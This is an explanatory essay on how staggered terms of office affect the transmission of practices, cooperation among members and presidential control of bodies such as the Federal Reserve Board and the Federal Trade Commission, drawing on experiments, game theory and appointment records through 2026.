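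Two pilot groups with two-minute time-outs settled on choosing only blue anagrams, which paid less than red. The experimenter eventually forced them to take some red anagrams, but the participants usually did not notice that no time-out followed, and they went straight back to blue. Baum and colleagues found that a group's accurate account of the game typically began with one person who guessed the length of the time-out and saw what it implied. Overlap could preserve this discovery only if someone in the group had made it.

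The consensus rule also gave experienced members a strong reason to teach, since nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed. Baum and colleagues suspect that experienced members would have taught less if everyone had chosen their own anagrams. A board that decides by majority may fall somewhere in between, because six members who agree can outvote a new seventh member and explain their reasons afterward.

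Caldwell and Eve tested more directly how the difficulty of judging results affects which practices last. Their participants built towers from dry spaghetti and modelling clay and earned 50 pence for every 10 centimetres of height. They worked in twenty chains of five people, who never met. Each saw only photographs of the two previous towers, and the first builder in each chain saw two towers made by the experimenters, either cubic or tripod-shaped. The experimenters told half the chains that their towers would have to survive structural tests before being measured. No such tests took place, but the warning made it harder to predict whether a new design would earn more.

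The third, fourth and fifth builders had never seen the experimenters' towers. Their own towers still resembled the original design significantly more than chance would predict when payoffs seemed uncertain, but not when payoffs seemed predictable. Builders copied the two designs about equally well, even though the chains that started from tripods built taller towers. The experiment was small. The researchers also excluded two chains in which participants may not have believed in the tests, but including them did not change which results were significant.

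Many of the bodies that use staggered terms get slow and noisy feedback. A change in interest rates can take a year or more to affect prices, and an electoral commission may run one national election every few years. Members therefore have good reason to rely on their predecessors, but they will also find it hard to tell which inherited practices are worth keeping. A practice may even get stronger as its justification disappears. *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (2024) describes a simulation in which learning agents were replaced a fifth at a time. A stereotype about the groups' skills grew stronger as the basis for it disappeared, and the agents' collective reward fell.

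Groups can also improve on what they inherit. Caldwell and Millen ran ten chains of ten people making paper aeroplanes and ten chains building spaghetti towers, replacing the longest-serving member with a newcomer at regular intervals. Later aeroplanes flew further and later towers were taller. In a further experiment with aeroplanes, they found no advantage in having more people in the group at once, which suggests that a newcomer may not need many experienced colleagues to learn from. But Mesoudi and Whiten point out that none of the replacement experiments they reviewed included a person working alone for as long as the whole chain. Such a person might have improved just as much.

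### What newcomers bring

Newcomers can also change what everyone else does. Caldwell and Millen describe a 1972 study of captive chimpanzees living in trios. Researchers repeatedly replaced the longest-standing member with an inexperienced one. The first two trios avoided two unfamiliar objects. A member of the third began to play with one of them, and later trios kept playing with it after that animal had left.

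The best-known model of how practices pass to newcomers is in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March 1991). Exploration is the search for new possibilities, and exploitation is the use and refinement of what people already know. In the model, reality consists of m yes-or-no facts (March used 30), each coded as 1 or −1. The organisation has n members (March used 50), each of whom believes 1, −1 or nothing (0) about each fact. The organisation's official beliefs, called its code, start at 0 on every fact. March ran each case 80 times.

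In every period, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's belief with probability p₁, unless the code has no belief about it. This is socialisation. Meanwhile, the code learns from members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of these better-informed members disagree with the code about a fact, the code stays as it is with probability

(1 − p₂)ᵏ

where p₂ measures how readily the code learns and k is the number of them who disagree minus the number who do not. For example, if p₂ is 0.5 and five of them disagree while two agree, k is 3 and the code has a 12.5 per cent chance of staying the same.

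In March's model, members and the organisation's code (its shared beliefs) learn from each other. Without turnover, everyone ends up with the same beliefs, some of them false, and learning stops. March found that rapid socialisation often makes this worse, because the code can learn only from people who still disagree with it. He then added turnover by giving each member a fixed chance, in each period, of being replaced by someone with random beliefs. When members learn slowly from the code, turnover makes the code less accurate, because people leave before they have learned or contributed much. When they learn quickly, moderate turnover makes it more accurate. The recruits know less on average than the people they replace, but some of what they believe is not already in the code.

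In this model, newcomers usually have to learn most of what the organisation knows before they can improve it. A recruit starts with random beliefs and is right about only ten of the 30 facts on average, so a code that is right about 24 has nothing to learn from such a person. If p₁ is 0.9, however, after one period the recruit has adopted most of the code's beliefs and kept only a few of their own. In about one case in 25, the recruit is now right about more facts than the code, and the code can learn from the difference.

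Turnover matters more when the world changes. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first, then fell until it was no better than chance, because everyone agreed and nobody noticed that the facts had changed. When a tenth of the members left in each period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge throughout. March warns that the benefit would shrink considerably if the organisation recruited people who already agreed with the code. An appointer who always chooses people like the sitting members would therefore lose much of the benefit of turnover.

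The model generously assumes that the code learns only from people who really are better informed. Baum's two pilot groups could not tell good choices from bad even when the experimenter showed them. A later extension, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also finds that low turnover helps and partly offsets overly rapid socialisation. It recommends choosing an organisation's policy-makers by performance rather than seniority, and judging them on shorter records when conditions are changing fast. By contrast, members of the laboratory trading groups that Chester Insko and colleagues studied in the 1980s developed their own seniority rules, which put the longest-serving person in charge.

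Some experimental evidence also goes against the idea that newcomers bring new ideas. In 1955 Arnold Rose and William Felton asked groups to interpret ink blots and moved some participants between groups. Mesoudi and Whiten report that groups with fixed membership produced more new interpretations, perhaps because people who moved could repeat what they had said before. This result fits March's model better than it first appears to, since people who have already exchanged ideas with other groups have less to add than strangers do. But ink blots have no right interpretation, so the experiment cannot show whether the new ideas were better.

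March's model supports moderate turnover but does not directly support staggering. In the model, people leave at random, and March varied how many leave without comparing gradual departures with the same number leaving all at once. The organization's code also survives in the model even if every member leaves. In a real body, part of the code exists only in people's heads, and staggering protects that part.

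### One at a time or all at once

One experiment comes close to testing concurrent terms. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher (2003) had successive pairs of people play a game in which both earned money only if they chose the same option, but each earned more from a different one. Both players left after their turn, so there was no overlap. Some pairs received a record of what all earlier pairs had chosen and earned, while others received advice from the previous pair, with reasons. According to Mesoudi and Whiten, the advice produced conventions that stayed stable for long periods, with brief bursts of rapid change, whereas behaviour kept fluctuating when pairs had only the record.

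A body can replace all its members at once and still keep its conventions if the departing members explain them to the new ones. Minutes and archives alone may not be enough. An advantage of staggered terms is that the members who stay can keep explaining for years and cover problems that nobody thought to mention at the handover.

Every July, the most senior residents (doctors in training) leave American teaching hospitals and new medical graduates arrive. Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, call this cohort turnover, meaning that many experienced workers leave together and a similar number of new ones arrive. A later version with Hummy Song, described in Roberto's *Employee Turnover* (2014), adds to the definition that the exit is planned, which matters because a hospital that knows the date can prepare for it.

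Huckman and Barro used patient records from about 700 hospitals a year between 1993 and 2001. They compared July and August with April and May, and used hospitals without residents to allow for seasonal changes in illness. In major teaching hospitals, which had at least one resident for every four beds, patients stayed 0.11 days longer after the changeover of residents, an increase of 1.9 per cent. The death rate rose by 0.12 percentage points from an average of 2.82 per cent, or about one extra death for every 820 admissions. In minor teaching hospitals, stays lengthened by 0.9 per cent and the death rate did not change significantly. The effects weakened over the autumn and had largely gone by early the next year.

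A residency programme is already staggered, though these results are often taken to support gradual replacement. Training usually lasts three to five years and one class leaves each July, so between two thirds and four fifths of the residents remain. That is at least as much overlap as the Senate's calendar guarantees. But high overlap gives limited protection if all the members change jobs on the same day, as residents do. Everyone who remains moves up a level, and a new doctor may start with the duties that someone with a year's experience had in June.

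Huckman and Barro did not compare new residents arriving in July with the same number arriving throughout the year. Spreading out arrivals would reduce the total harm only if harm grows faster than the number of novices, for example because supervisors cannot keep up. The evidence is mixed. Major teaching hospitals had about five times as many residents per bed as minor ones, but their increase in length of stay was only a little over twice as large. Mortality rose significantly in major hospitals as a group, yet the hospitals that relied most on residents had no significant increase. Huckman and Barro tentatively attribute this to closer supervision. Senior physicians and nurses do not turn over in July, and they may provide the most important overlap.

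Several smaller studies had found no increase in deaths, including one of intensive care patients in 28 Ohio hospitals. Huckman and Barro think those samples were too small to detect an increase. Mark is more sceptical, arguing in *The July Effect That Wasn't* that the idea spread through teaching hospitals largely because it sounded obviously true. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and its absence in some hospitals suggests that good supervision can make up for much inexperience.

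Gradual turnover also has costs. Huckman and Barro cite experiments by Linda Argote and colleagues in which turnover reduced groups' performance on average, especially on simple tasks. They also cite earlier work by Argote and Dennis Epple suggesting that turnover does little harm where the work is standardised and newcomers can learn it from written procedures.

The most serious objection to steady individual replacement comes from the US Army's experience. In Vietnam, most soldiers served one-year tours that started and ended on individual dates, so units were continually losing experienced men and taking in strangers. Critics argued that this destroyed cohesion, the trust that makes soldiers take risks for one another. In the early 1980s the Army tried an alternative called COHORT, in which soldiers trained together and stayed in the same company for about three years. Army researchers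 generally found stronger bonds among these soldiers than in companies that received replacements one by one.

But replacing a whole unit removes its experienced members all at once, which staggering is meant to avoid. A COHORT company lost its experienced soldiers this way when their time was up, and a unit that leaves a war zone takes its knowledge of the area with it. When the Army rotated whole units through Iraq and Afghanistan, outgoing soldiers worked alongside their successors for a week or two before leaving. In that time, they could pass on the location of a dangerous road more easily than a relationship with a village leader that had taken months to build.

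In Vietnam, the US Army also combined individual replacement with very short terms. With evenly spaced one-year tours, a company keeps only half its soldiers after six months, even if it has no casualties. With three-year tours, it would keep 83 per cent over the same period while still replacing people individually. Some of the damage that critics attributed to individual replacement may therefore have come from the length of the tour. However, a long tour in a war zone has obvious drawbacks, and even after three years together, soldiers who arrived separately might have weaker bonds than soldiers who had trained as a group.

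## How overlapping terms help a body keep its promises

A newcomer may learn a body's practices perfectly and still not want to follow the burdensome ones. Suppose a three-member electoral commission has promised to investigate every complaint about an election, including those against parties its members support. Each member who takes on a share of this work loses time and friends, while all three benefit from the commission's good reputation, so each would rather leave the work to the other two.

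A member who will sit with the same colleagues for years has a reason not to shirk, because colleagues who notice may stop investigating too. If all three members leave on the same day, that reason disappears in the last year, so nobody investigates. In the year before, members know that nobody will investigate next year whatever they do now, so they have no reason to investigate either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

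Game theorists call this backward induction. They usually study it in the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) gives the standard result when a group plays a fixed number of rounds. The only equilibrium, meaning a set of plans no player would gain by changing alone, has everyone defecting in every round.

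When terms are staggered, members do not all leave in the same year. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) bases a theory of long-lived organisations on such overlapping careers. People with limited careers have more reason to cooperate if the organisation will outlast them, and it can be best to give the youngest the hardest tasks.

### Three members with three-year terms

Suppose each of three commissioners serves a single three-year term, and one seat changes every year. A member who upholds the promise for a year loses 2 points, and all three members, including that one, gain 1. A member who upholds it alone has a net loss of 1, but if all three uphold it, each has a net gain of 1.

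The commission's practice is for members to uphold the promise in their first two years and not in their last. If a member fails to uphold it in either of the first two years, nobody upholds it again. As long as the practice lasts, two members uphold the promise each year, so everyone gains 2 and those two each lose 2. The table compares one member's choices when the others follow the practice.

| What the member does | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
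|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the practice | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lapses in year 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lapses in year 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Upholds the promise in all three years | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Members do best by following the practice. A second-year member who breaks it gets 1 immediately but loses the 2 they would have received in their last year. With concurrent terms and no reappointment, backward induction implies that everyone gets 0, although three members who could bind themselves would each get 3.

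Even under staggered terms, members shirk in their last year. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, show that in groups of any size, no equilibrium has members working in their last period, because the group cannot punish someone who is leaving. Larger groups lose less from this. Under their conditions, the practice in the example survives any cost up to 2.5. If seven members serve seven periods each and only the departing member shirks, it survives a cost of just over 6, and one member in seven is idle instead of one in three. A board that decides by majority can usually manage with one idle member, unless its members are split four to three and the departing member holds the deciding vote.

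Early departures weaken the incentive, since a newcomer has to wait two years for the reward. If members have more than about a 29 per cent chance of leaving each year, the newcomer's expected reward is less than the 1 available immediately from lapsing. Uneven spacing also weakens the incentive. Suppose a resignation leaves two of the three seats with the same expiry date, as can happen when replacements get full terms. In their second year, those two members would earn 2 whether they complied or lapsed, so even a small chance of leaving early would make lapsing the better choice. A rule that replacements serve only the unexpired term prevents this.

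Staggered terms make the cooperative practice possible but do not ensure that members adopt it. If nobody expects anyone to uphold the promise, nobody will, which is also an equilibrium. Dickson and Shepsle also describe practices in which members start contributing only in mid-career, or take breaks between periods of work. They show that for every practice that spares the newest members, a person joining the group would prefer some other practice in which members work first and rest later.

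### When concurrent terms also work

The argument against concurrent terms is weaker if members can be reappointed. Suppose all three terms end together but members may return, and any new members take up the practice. If everyone upholds the promise every year, each member earns 1 a year, or 3 a term. A member in the last year of a term could gain 1 by lapsing, but would give up whatever they might earn in further terms. The member no longer gains by lapsing once the chance of winning each further term reaches one in four. The House of Representatives, where most members who run again win, can therefore sustain promises without staggering.

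Backward induction also depends on everyone knowing when the game will end. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studies players who each privately know a date by which the game must end. Cooperation can survive even when these dates are closely correlated, so that each player has a good idea of what the others know. Public calendars for terms of office remove most of this uncertainty, though members may still not know who will resign early or win another term.

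*Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* shows that a group can also sustain cooperation, even over a fixed number of rounds, if it is able to expel defectors. The threat of expulsion is harder to believe if a smaller group would hurt the remaining members. Many public bodies cannot use this threat because the law does not let members dismiss each other.

### What Salant, Kandori and Smith add

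A folk theorem shows that patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. The classic versions concern players who stay forever. *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players* (Salant, 1991) extended the idea to players who come and go. Salant later used overlapping generations to study how regulators deal with firms.

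Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that members can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if their careers and the periods in which they overlap are both long enough. His proof does not need the extra condition that ordinary folk theorems for three or more players usually require, which ensures that the group can punish one member without hurting all the others equally. Kim and Morooka (2023), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, report that Kandori assumed members care about later years as much as the present, but noted that the result also holds if they are slightly less patient.

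Smith (1992), in *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games*, dealt with impatience more fully. In one version of his theorem, terms must be long enough, and the patience members need depends on the length chosen, so a longer term may require more patience. In the other, the same degree of patience is enough for all terms above a minimum length.

Long overlaps matter because punishment takes time. Morooka (2022), in *A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games*, shows how a group can handle misconduct near a retirement. In the last stretch before the oldest member leaves, the others do whatever benefits that member most. The oldest member behaves well until then to keep this bonus, just as the second-year commissioner works for the 2 that comes in the last year. If a younger member misbehaves just before the retirement, the others wait until the oldest has gone and then punish the offender together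 with the newcomer.

Overlap also lets members trade favours over time. A member who strongly prefers early rewards would rather receive favours on arrival and return them later, the reverse of Cremer's hard start. Kim and Morooka show that such trades widen the range of possible outcomes, and that this range shrinks as members become more patient. Morooka proves that members can sustain nearly all the gains from these trades if they are patient and their careers are long enough for their level of patience.

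The theorems do not establish how many years would be enough for a real board. Three years were enough in the example, but everyone in it can see exactly who lapsed and when. The theorems also assume that each member has a separate career to protect, which is doubtful for AI agents that share one model.

### Knowing about a lapse and punishing it

Suppose new commissioners know nothing about what happened before they arrived. A second-year member breaks the promise and earns 1. The following year, the colleague who saw this stops working, but the newcomer doesn't know about it and keeps the promise, which gives the offender another 1. The offender's total is 2, the same as for complying, so the threat no longer deters anyone.

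The colleague could tell the newcomer about the lapse, but has a good reason not to. If the newcomer finds out, cooperation ends and the colleague earns nothing more. Otherwise, the colleague can continue as usual and collect 2 in the last year. Experienced members may therefore teach newcomers the body's practices while hiding its failures, so a public record is valuable even where memberships overlap.

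Members must also believe that the others will carry out the punishment. After a lapse, the next year's three commissioners would all do better to forgive it, since each can expect 2 from resuming cooperation and 0 otherwise. But a newcomer who expects forgiveness can lapse in the first year, work in the second and collect 2 in the third, for a total of 3. Stopping cooperation for one year would deter a second-year member but not a newcomer, who could lapse, wait a year and still earn 3. Two years would deter both, provided members didn't agree to cut the punishment short.

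People may also punish the wrong members. Otten (2023), in *Cooperation in changing groups*, used laboratory experiments, a large online game and a field experiment to study what happens when newcomers join. Newcomers largely came to conform, but group members punished them more than they punished existing members for breaking the group's norms. If commission members were similarly lenient with colleagues in their second year, every member would have a reason to lapse in that year.

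### Laboratory tests

Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, tested a very simple version in which students played one after another. Each student knew what all the earlier players had chosen and made a single choice, which affected their own earnings and their predecessor's. Each earned 50 guilders if everyone cooperated and 30 if nobody did. A student who defected earned 70 if their successor cooperated, and one who cooperated earned 15 if their successor defected. After each choice there was a 90 per cent chance that another player would follow.

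Only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative. In a second set of sessions, students received a recommendation to cooperate if all earlier players had done so and otherwise to defect, and 11 of 30 choices were cooperative. Offerman and colleagues also asked students to write down complete strategies. Even with the recommendation, 42 per cent chose to defect whatever the others had done.

A computer simulation then combined these strategies in random order. With the recommendation, cooperation started at 37 per cent but soon fell to 7 per cent, below the 18 per cent reached without the recommendation. A single defector could stop everyone who followed the recommended rule from cooperating. Replacing that rule with one that did not punish players for punishing others raised cooperation to 23 per cent. The threat of punishment sustains cooperation in theory, but it can destroy cooperation when some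 members would never have cooperated.

*Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015) used standing groups, which are closer to real boards. Groups of four students repeatedly divided 100 tokens between themselves and a common fund. A token was worth 10 cents to a student who kept it, or 4 cents to each of the four if it went into the fund. Some groups stayed together for 12 rounds. In others, one member left every three rounds, and students who served a full term also stayed for 12 rounds.

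In their twelfth and last round, students in the staggered groups gave 16 per cent of their tokens, compared with 5 per cent in the fixed groups. Over the whole experiment, the staggered groups gave 26 per cent on average and the fixed groups 23 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cremer's mechanism is unlikely to explain the last-round result, because newcomers did not learn what had happened before they arrived, and by Duffy and Lafky's analysis self-interested players should have given nothing in either kind of group. Departing students may have been returning the generosity of newcomers, who gave 44 per cent on average in their first round.

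*An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (Xu and Potters, 2018) is the most direct test. Some two-member organisations in the experiment replaced one member at a time, while others replaced both together. Newcomers to the overlapping organisations responded to what had happened before, as the theory requires, but this did not raise cooperation much, and Xu and Potters found "at best weak support" for the idea that overlapping membership helps. Real colleagues can talk to each other and usually have longer to build trust than students in a laboratory, but so far the experiments give little reason to expect overlap alone to produce cooperation.

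### Keeping promises that harm outsiders

Suppose the commissioners promise to stay silent about each other's bribes. Each member who stays silent takes on 2 units of risk and gives each of the three members 1 unit of protection. The calculation is the same as before, so staggered terms can sustain the silence while concurrent terms without reappointment cannot. This calculation excludes the voters' losses. Kandori's "mutually beneficial" outcomes benefit the members, but people outside the body may be much worse off.

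A corrupt arrangement of this kind has the same weakness as Offerman's recommended rule. One new commissioner who reports bribes regardless of the personal consequences would end it, and staggered terms give the appointer a chance every year to choose such a person. But an arrangement whose members forgive occasional lapses would be harder to break, and an appointer who shares in the bribes will choose someone else.

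*Interactions across multiple games* (2025) considers organisations in which the same relationships can support both good and bad cooperation. Police officers, for example, need colleagues who will back them up in danger, but they may also cover for each other when they take bribes. The paper examines when an organisation should assign these situations to separate teams and when to the same ones. It also considers moving teams between tasks after a time or in response to events. A government could apply similar reasoning to terms of office, staggering them where members mainly need to rely on one another and replacing everyone together where collusion is the greater danger.

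## Central bank boards and commissions: limiting what one president can appoint

Staggered terms also divide a public board's appointments among successive presidents. A president who can fill only one seat every two years has to accept members whom earlier presidents chose. Advocates expect this to keep policy steady when a new president takes office.

Whether limiting a president's appointments keeps policy stable depends on how the members' views are spread. Suppose seven governors set an interest rate by majority vote, and their preferred rates are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 per cent. They will settle on the median, 3.5, because a majority prefers it to any higher rate and another majority prefers it to any lower one. If a president replaces the governor who wants 5 per cent with someone who wants zero, the median falls only to 3. But if four governors want 4 per cent and three want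 2, replacing one of the four can halve the rate at once. Limiting appointments does little to stabilize policy when a board is divided into two camps, so it matters whether presidents appoint partisans or moderates.

### Why a partisan president might choose a moderate

The economist Christopher Waller modelled this choice in 1992 as bargaining between a president who nominates and a Senate that can refuse. Waller (1998) later explained in *Appointing the Median Voter of a Policy Board* that the 1992 model in effect describes a board with a single member and focuses mainly on how close the appointment falls to the next election. A hostile Senate loses little by waiting if an election is near, since its own party may soon make the nomination.

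In the 1998 model, the appointee serves on a three-member board. Members have three-period terms, one of which expires each period, and the median member decides policy. Policy is a number between 0 and 1, and one party wants 0 while the other wants 1. The president may make one nomination per vacancy each period. If the Senate rejects the nominee, the seat stays empty until the next period, and the two remaining members compromise. Everyone knows what each nominee would do in office.

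Suppose the two sitting members both want 0.5, and the president's party wants 1. Appointing a third member who also wants 1 doesn't change policy immediately, because the median is still 0.5. But in the next period one of the moderates leaves. The remaining members then want 0.5 and 1, so policy cannot fall below 0.5 whoever fills the vacancy, and it may rise to 1. A Senate controlled by the other party can anticipate this and reject the nominee. The two moderates will keep policy at 0.5 for now, and the Senate's party may hold the presidency by the next period. The president therefore does better to nominate another moderate.

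In the benchmark version of the model, presidents always choose someone who agrees with the sitting members, and policy never changes. If the winning party set policy itself, policy would swing between 0 and 1. Waller (2000) reports the same result in *Policy Boards and Policy Smoothing* and adds that policy ends up where the parties would have put it by bargaining cooperatively. Oddly, frequent elections help produce this stability, because they give the Senate more bargaining power.

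The benchmark holds only if elections are frequent compared with board terms, each party's chance of winning stays constant, the parties are indifferent to risk, and opposing parties always control the presidency and the Senate. Waller found that relaxing any of these conditions makes policy less stable, though still more stable than when elected politicians set it. Longer terms or more seats can usually restore much of the lost stability.

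The assumption of divided government is the one that most obviously fails to hold in practice. With a friendly Senate, the president in the example can appoint a partisan in one period and another in the next, and the second appointment moves policy all the way to 1. On a seven-seat board of moderates, it would take four such appointments. Without an opposing Senate, staggered terms only slow the president down. Waller also left out deaths and resignations, and assumed that nobody can dismiss a member.

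Sibert and Mihov model a central bank committee whose members have overlapping terms and keep their preferences private. The committee produces less inflation than a policymaker who tried to minimise society's losses, but it is still likely to respond to large economic shocks. Because their views are unknown, members have a reason to build a reputation for resisting inflation, whatever the president who appointed them wanted.

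Long terms keep a single election from upsetting monetary policy, but they can also leave people in office after the public's preferences have changed. Waller and Carl Walsh examined this drawback in a 1996 article on the best length of a central banker's term. If terms of T years are evenly spaced and everyone serves a full one, the average member was appointed T/2 years ago, or seven years ago on a board with fourteen-year terms. At the end of May 2026, the average governor of the Federal Reserve had been appointed or reappointed about five years earlier.

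### Eight appointments instead of four

The Federal Reserve's schedule of staggered terms gives a two-term president four seats to fill, but Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush each appointed eight governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026). Bill Clinton and Barack Obama appointed six each, and Jimmy Carter appointed six in a single term. These figures exclude reappointments.

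Governors rarely stay for fourteen years. Since 1936 half have served 5.2 years or less, and the average is 6.8 years. At that average, about one of the seven seats opens each year, or about eight in two presidential terms. The Federal Reserve's *Board of Governors Members, 1914-Present* shows that only William McChesney Martin, George Mitchell and Alan Greenspan completed a full fourteen-year term, and all three had first served part of another governor's term.

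The unexpired-term rule keeps expiry dates evenly spaced, but it adds appointments at irregular times. When a member leaves early, a replacement serves only the rest of the term, and the seat opens again when that term expires. The same president can therefore fill one seat twice.

The table shows how long each president from Carter to Biden took to have four appointees sitting at once. It combines the service dates on the Federal Reserve's list with the Congressional Research Service's record of reappointments, and counts as an appointee anyone the president had appointed or reappointed as a governor.

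| President | Took office | Fourth appointee seated | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter | January 1977 | July 1979 | 2.5 |
| Reagan | January 1981 | February 1986 | 5.0 |
| George H. W. Bush | January 1989 | December 1991 | 2.9 |
| Clinton | January 1993 | November 1997 | 4.8 |
| George W. Bush | January 2001 | August 2002 | 1.5 |
| Obama | January 2009 | May 2012 | 3.3 |
| Trump, first term | January 2017 | December 2020 | 3.9 |
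| Biden | January 2021 | September 2023 | 2.6 |

The eight presidents took an average of 3.3 years to fill four seats, less than half the seven years it would take through scheduled term expirations alone. Six of them did so within their first four years in office. By August 1988, Reagan's appointees held all seven seats.

A president who has appointed four governors may still not control the board. Obama appointed Jerome Powell, a Republican, and Donald Trump made him chair and later fell out with him. But an appointed majority can affect decisions quickly. Reagan's fourth appointee joined the board on 7 February 1986, and on 24 February the four outvoted the chair, Paul Volcker, to cut the discount rate, at which the Federal Reserve lends to banks. The board reversed the decision the same day and made the cut in March, together with Germany and Japan. Even a united board does not set the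 main interest rate alone. The governors hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets it, and presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks hold the other five.

Vacancies also disrupt the schedule that limits each president's appointments. The periods in which all seven seats were filled, as listed by the Congressional Research Service, cover only about 41 per cent of the time since August 1979. In 2018 four seats were vacant. Some vacancies came from slow nominations and others from senators who would not confirm a president's choice. A long vacancy can pass an appointment to the next president. Two governors left in 1998 and 1999, under Clinton, and nobody replaced them until December 2001, under Bush. That helps to explain why Bush needed only a year and a half.

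Waller later benefited from such a gap. In 2020 Trump appointed him to an unexpired term in a seat that had been empty for nearly seven years, since Sarah Bloom Raskin left in March 2014, and the Senate confirmed him by 48 votes to 47. In his model, rejecting a nominee delays the appointment by one period. In practice, a Senate that expects to like the next president better can wait for years, because the remaining governors can keep working without a full board.

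### The board in 2026

The Federal Reserve listed the same seven governors at the end of July 2026 as in late May, when Kevin Warsh became chair. The table shows which president most recently appointed each of them as a governor.

| Governor | On the board since | Appointed by | Term ends on 31 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome Powell | 2012 | Obama | 2028 |
| Christopher Waller | 2020 | Trump | 2030 |
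| Michael Barr | 2022 | Biden | 2032 |
| Michelle Bowman | 2018 | Trump | 2034 |
| Philip Jefferson | 2022 | Biden | 2036 |
| Lisa Cook | 2022 | Biden | 2038 |
| Kevin Warsh | 2026 | Trump | 2040 |

The expiry dates are perfectly spaced, despite all the resignations and vacancies. Trump's appointees hold three seats, one short of a majority.

The fourth seat depends largely on Powell. The chair's four-year term is separate from the term as governor, so a president can usually choose a new chair before the current chair's term as governor expires. Most chairs leave the board when they lose the chairmanship, but Powell stayed on as a governor after his time as chair ended in May 2026. Marriner Eccles did the same in 1948 and remained for another three and a half years.

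If Powell had left in May, Trump could have nominated a fourth governor while Republicans still had about seven months of Senate control. Democrats won the Senate in November 2026 and take over in January 2027, and the next regular Senate elections are in November 2028. If Powell serves out his term, Trump's nominee to succeed him in early 2028 is therefore likely to face a Senate controlled by the other party, as in Waller's benchmark. Because a governor may stay until a successor takes office, rejecting the nominee could keep Powell on the board instead of leaving the seat empty, an option that the Senate in Waller's benchmark lacks.

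The European Central Bank limits political influence differently. Its six Executive Board members serve non-renewable eight-year terms, so they have no reason to please governments in order to be reappointed. The leaders of the euro countries choose them by qualified majority. The board members share the bank's main decision-making body with the governors of the national central banks, who outnumber them, so no single government could appoint a majority of that body even if all six terms ended on the same day.

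The bank's founders staggered the first board anyway, by giving its members terms of four to eight years in 1998. But each later appointee has received a full eight years, even when replacing someone who left early, so the spacing has drifted. Three terms that began between June 2019 and January 2020, including that of the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, were all due to end in 2027. On the Federal Reserve Board, such a cluster would greatly increase the sitting US president's influence. In Europe, it lets many governments bargain over several posts together, which is less dangerous to the bank's independence, but the board could still lose half its experience in one year.

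### When a president can dismiss the members

Both designs assume that members can stay until their terms end. In Europe, only the Court of Justice can remove an Executive Board member, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies. In the United States, the main protection for staggered boards was the rule that presidents could remove members only for cause. Until 2026, that rule rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In that 1935 case, the Supreme Court ruled against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission over policy.

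The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five members with staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Under the 1914 law that created the commission, the president may dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. If the terms are evenly spaced, a seat opens every 1.4 years, so a new president who fills seats only as terms expire will have appointed three of the five members after roughly three to four years.

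New presidents usually gained a partisan majority much sooner. Because of the party limit, a president often inherits three commissioners from the other party and two from their own, and has to replace only one of the three. By custom, the outgoing chair resigns. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. Lina Khan, the Democratic chair, left a few weeks later, which put Trump one confirmation away from a Republican majority.

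Neal Devins and David Lewis examined these changes of majority in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (2008). They argued that commissioners had become more loyal to their parties as American politics polarised, so a president had more trouble with a commission before gaining a majority on it and less afterwards. On this view, staggering delayed a president's control of a commission but did not make its members moderate, roughly as Waller's model would predict when the parties do not have to compromise over nominees.

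In March 2025, before the confirmation, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He alleged no neglect or misconduct. The commission went from five members to two in about two months, so only 40 per cent of its members carried over, whereas the expiry of one term would have left 80 per cent. The dismissals also gave him a one-party commission without any new appointments. The law limits how many members may come from one party, but it does not require the president to keep any from the other.

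On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution entitled President Trump to dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. The commission makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States, and Roberts classed all of this as executive work. He concluded that the people who do it must answer to the president, and that the president must be able to dismiss them.

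Roberts argued that voters cannot hold a government accountable if they do not know who is responsible for its decisions. When one president controls the agencies, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that officials who are free of the president are still subject to politics, since they often become more dependent on Congress.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Supreme Court's three dissenters, replied that presidents already had plenty of influence. They choose the chair, shape the budget and can dismiss a commissioner who neglects the job, and the commission's priorities had changed from one administration to the next. She also denied that more accountability to the president is always better. Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, had feared that an unlimited power of dismissal would turn officials into "the mere tools and creatures of the president". An agency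 run by such officials might punish the president's enemies and favour allies.

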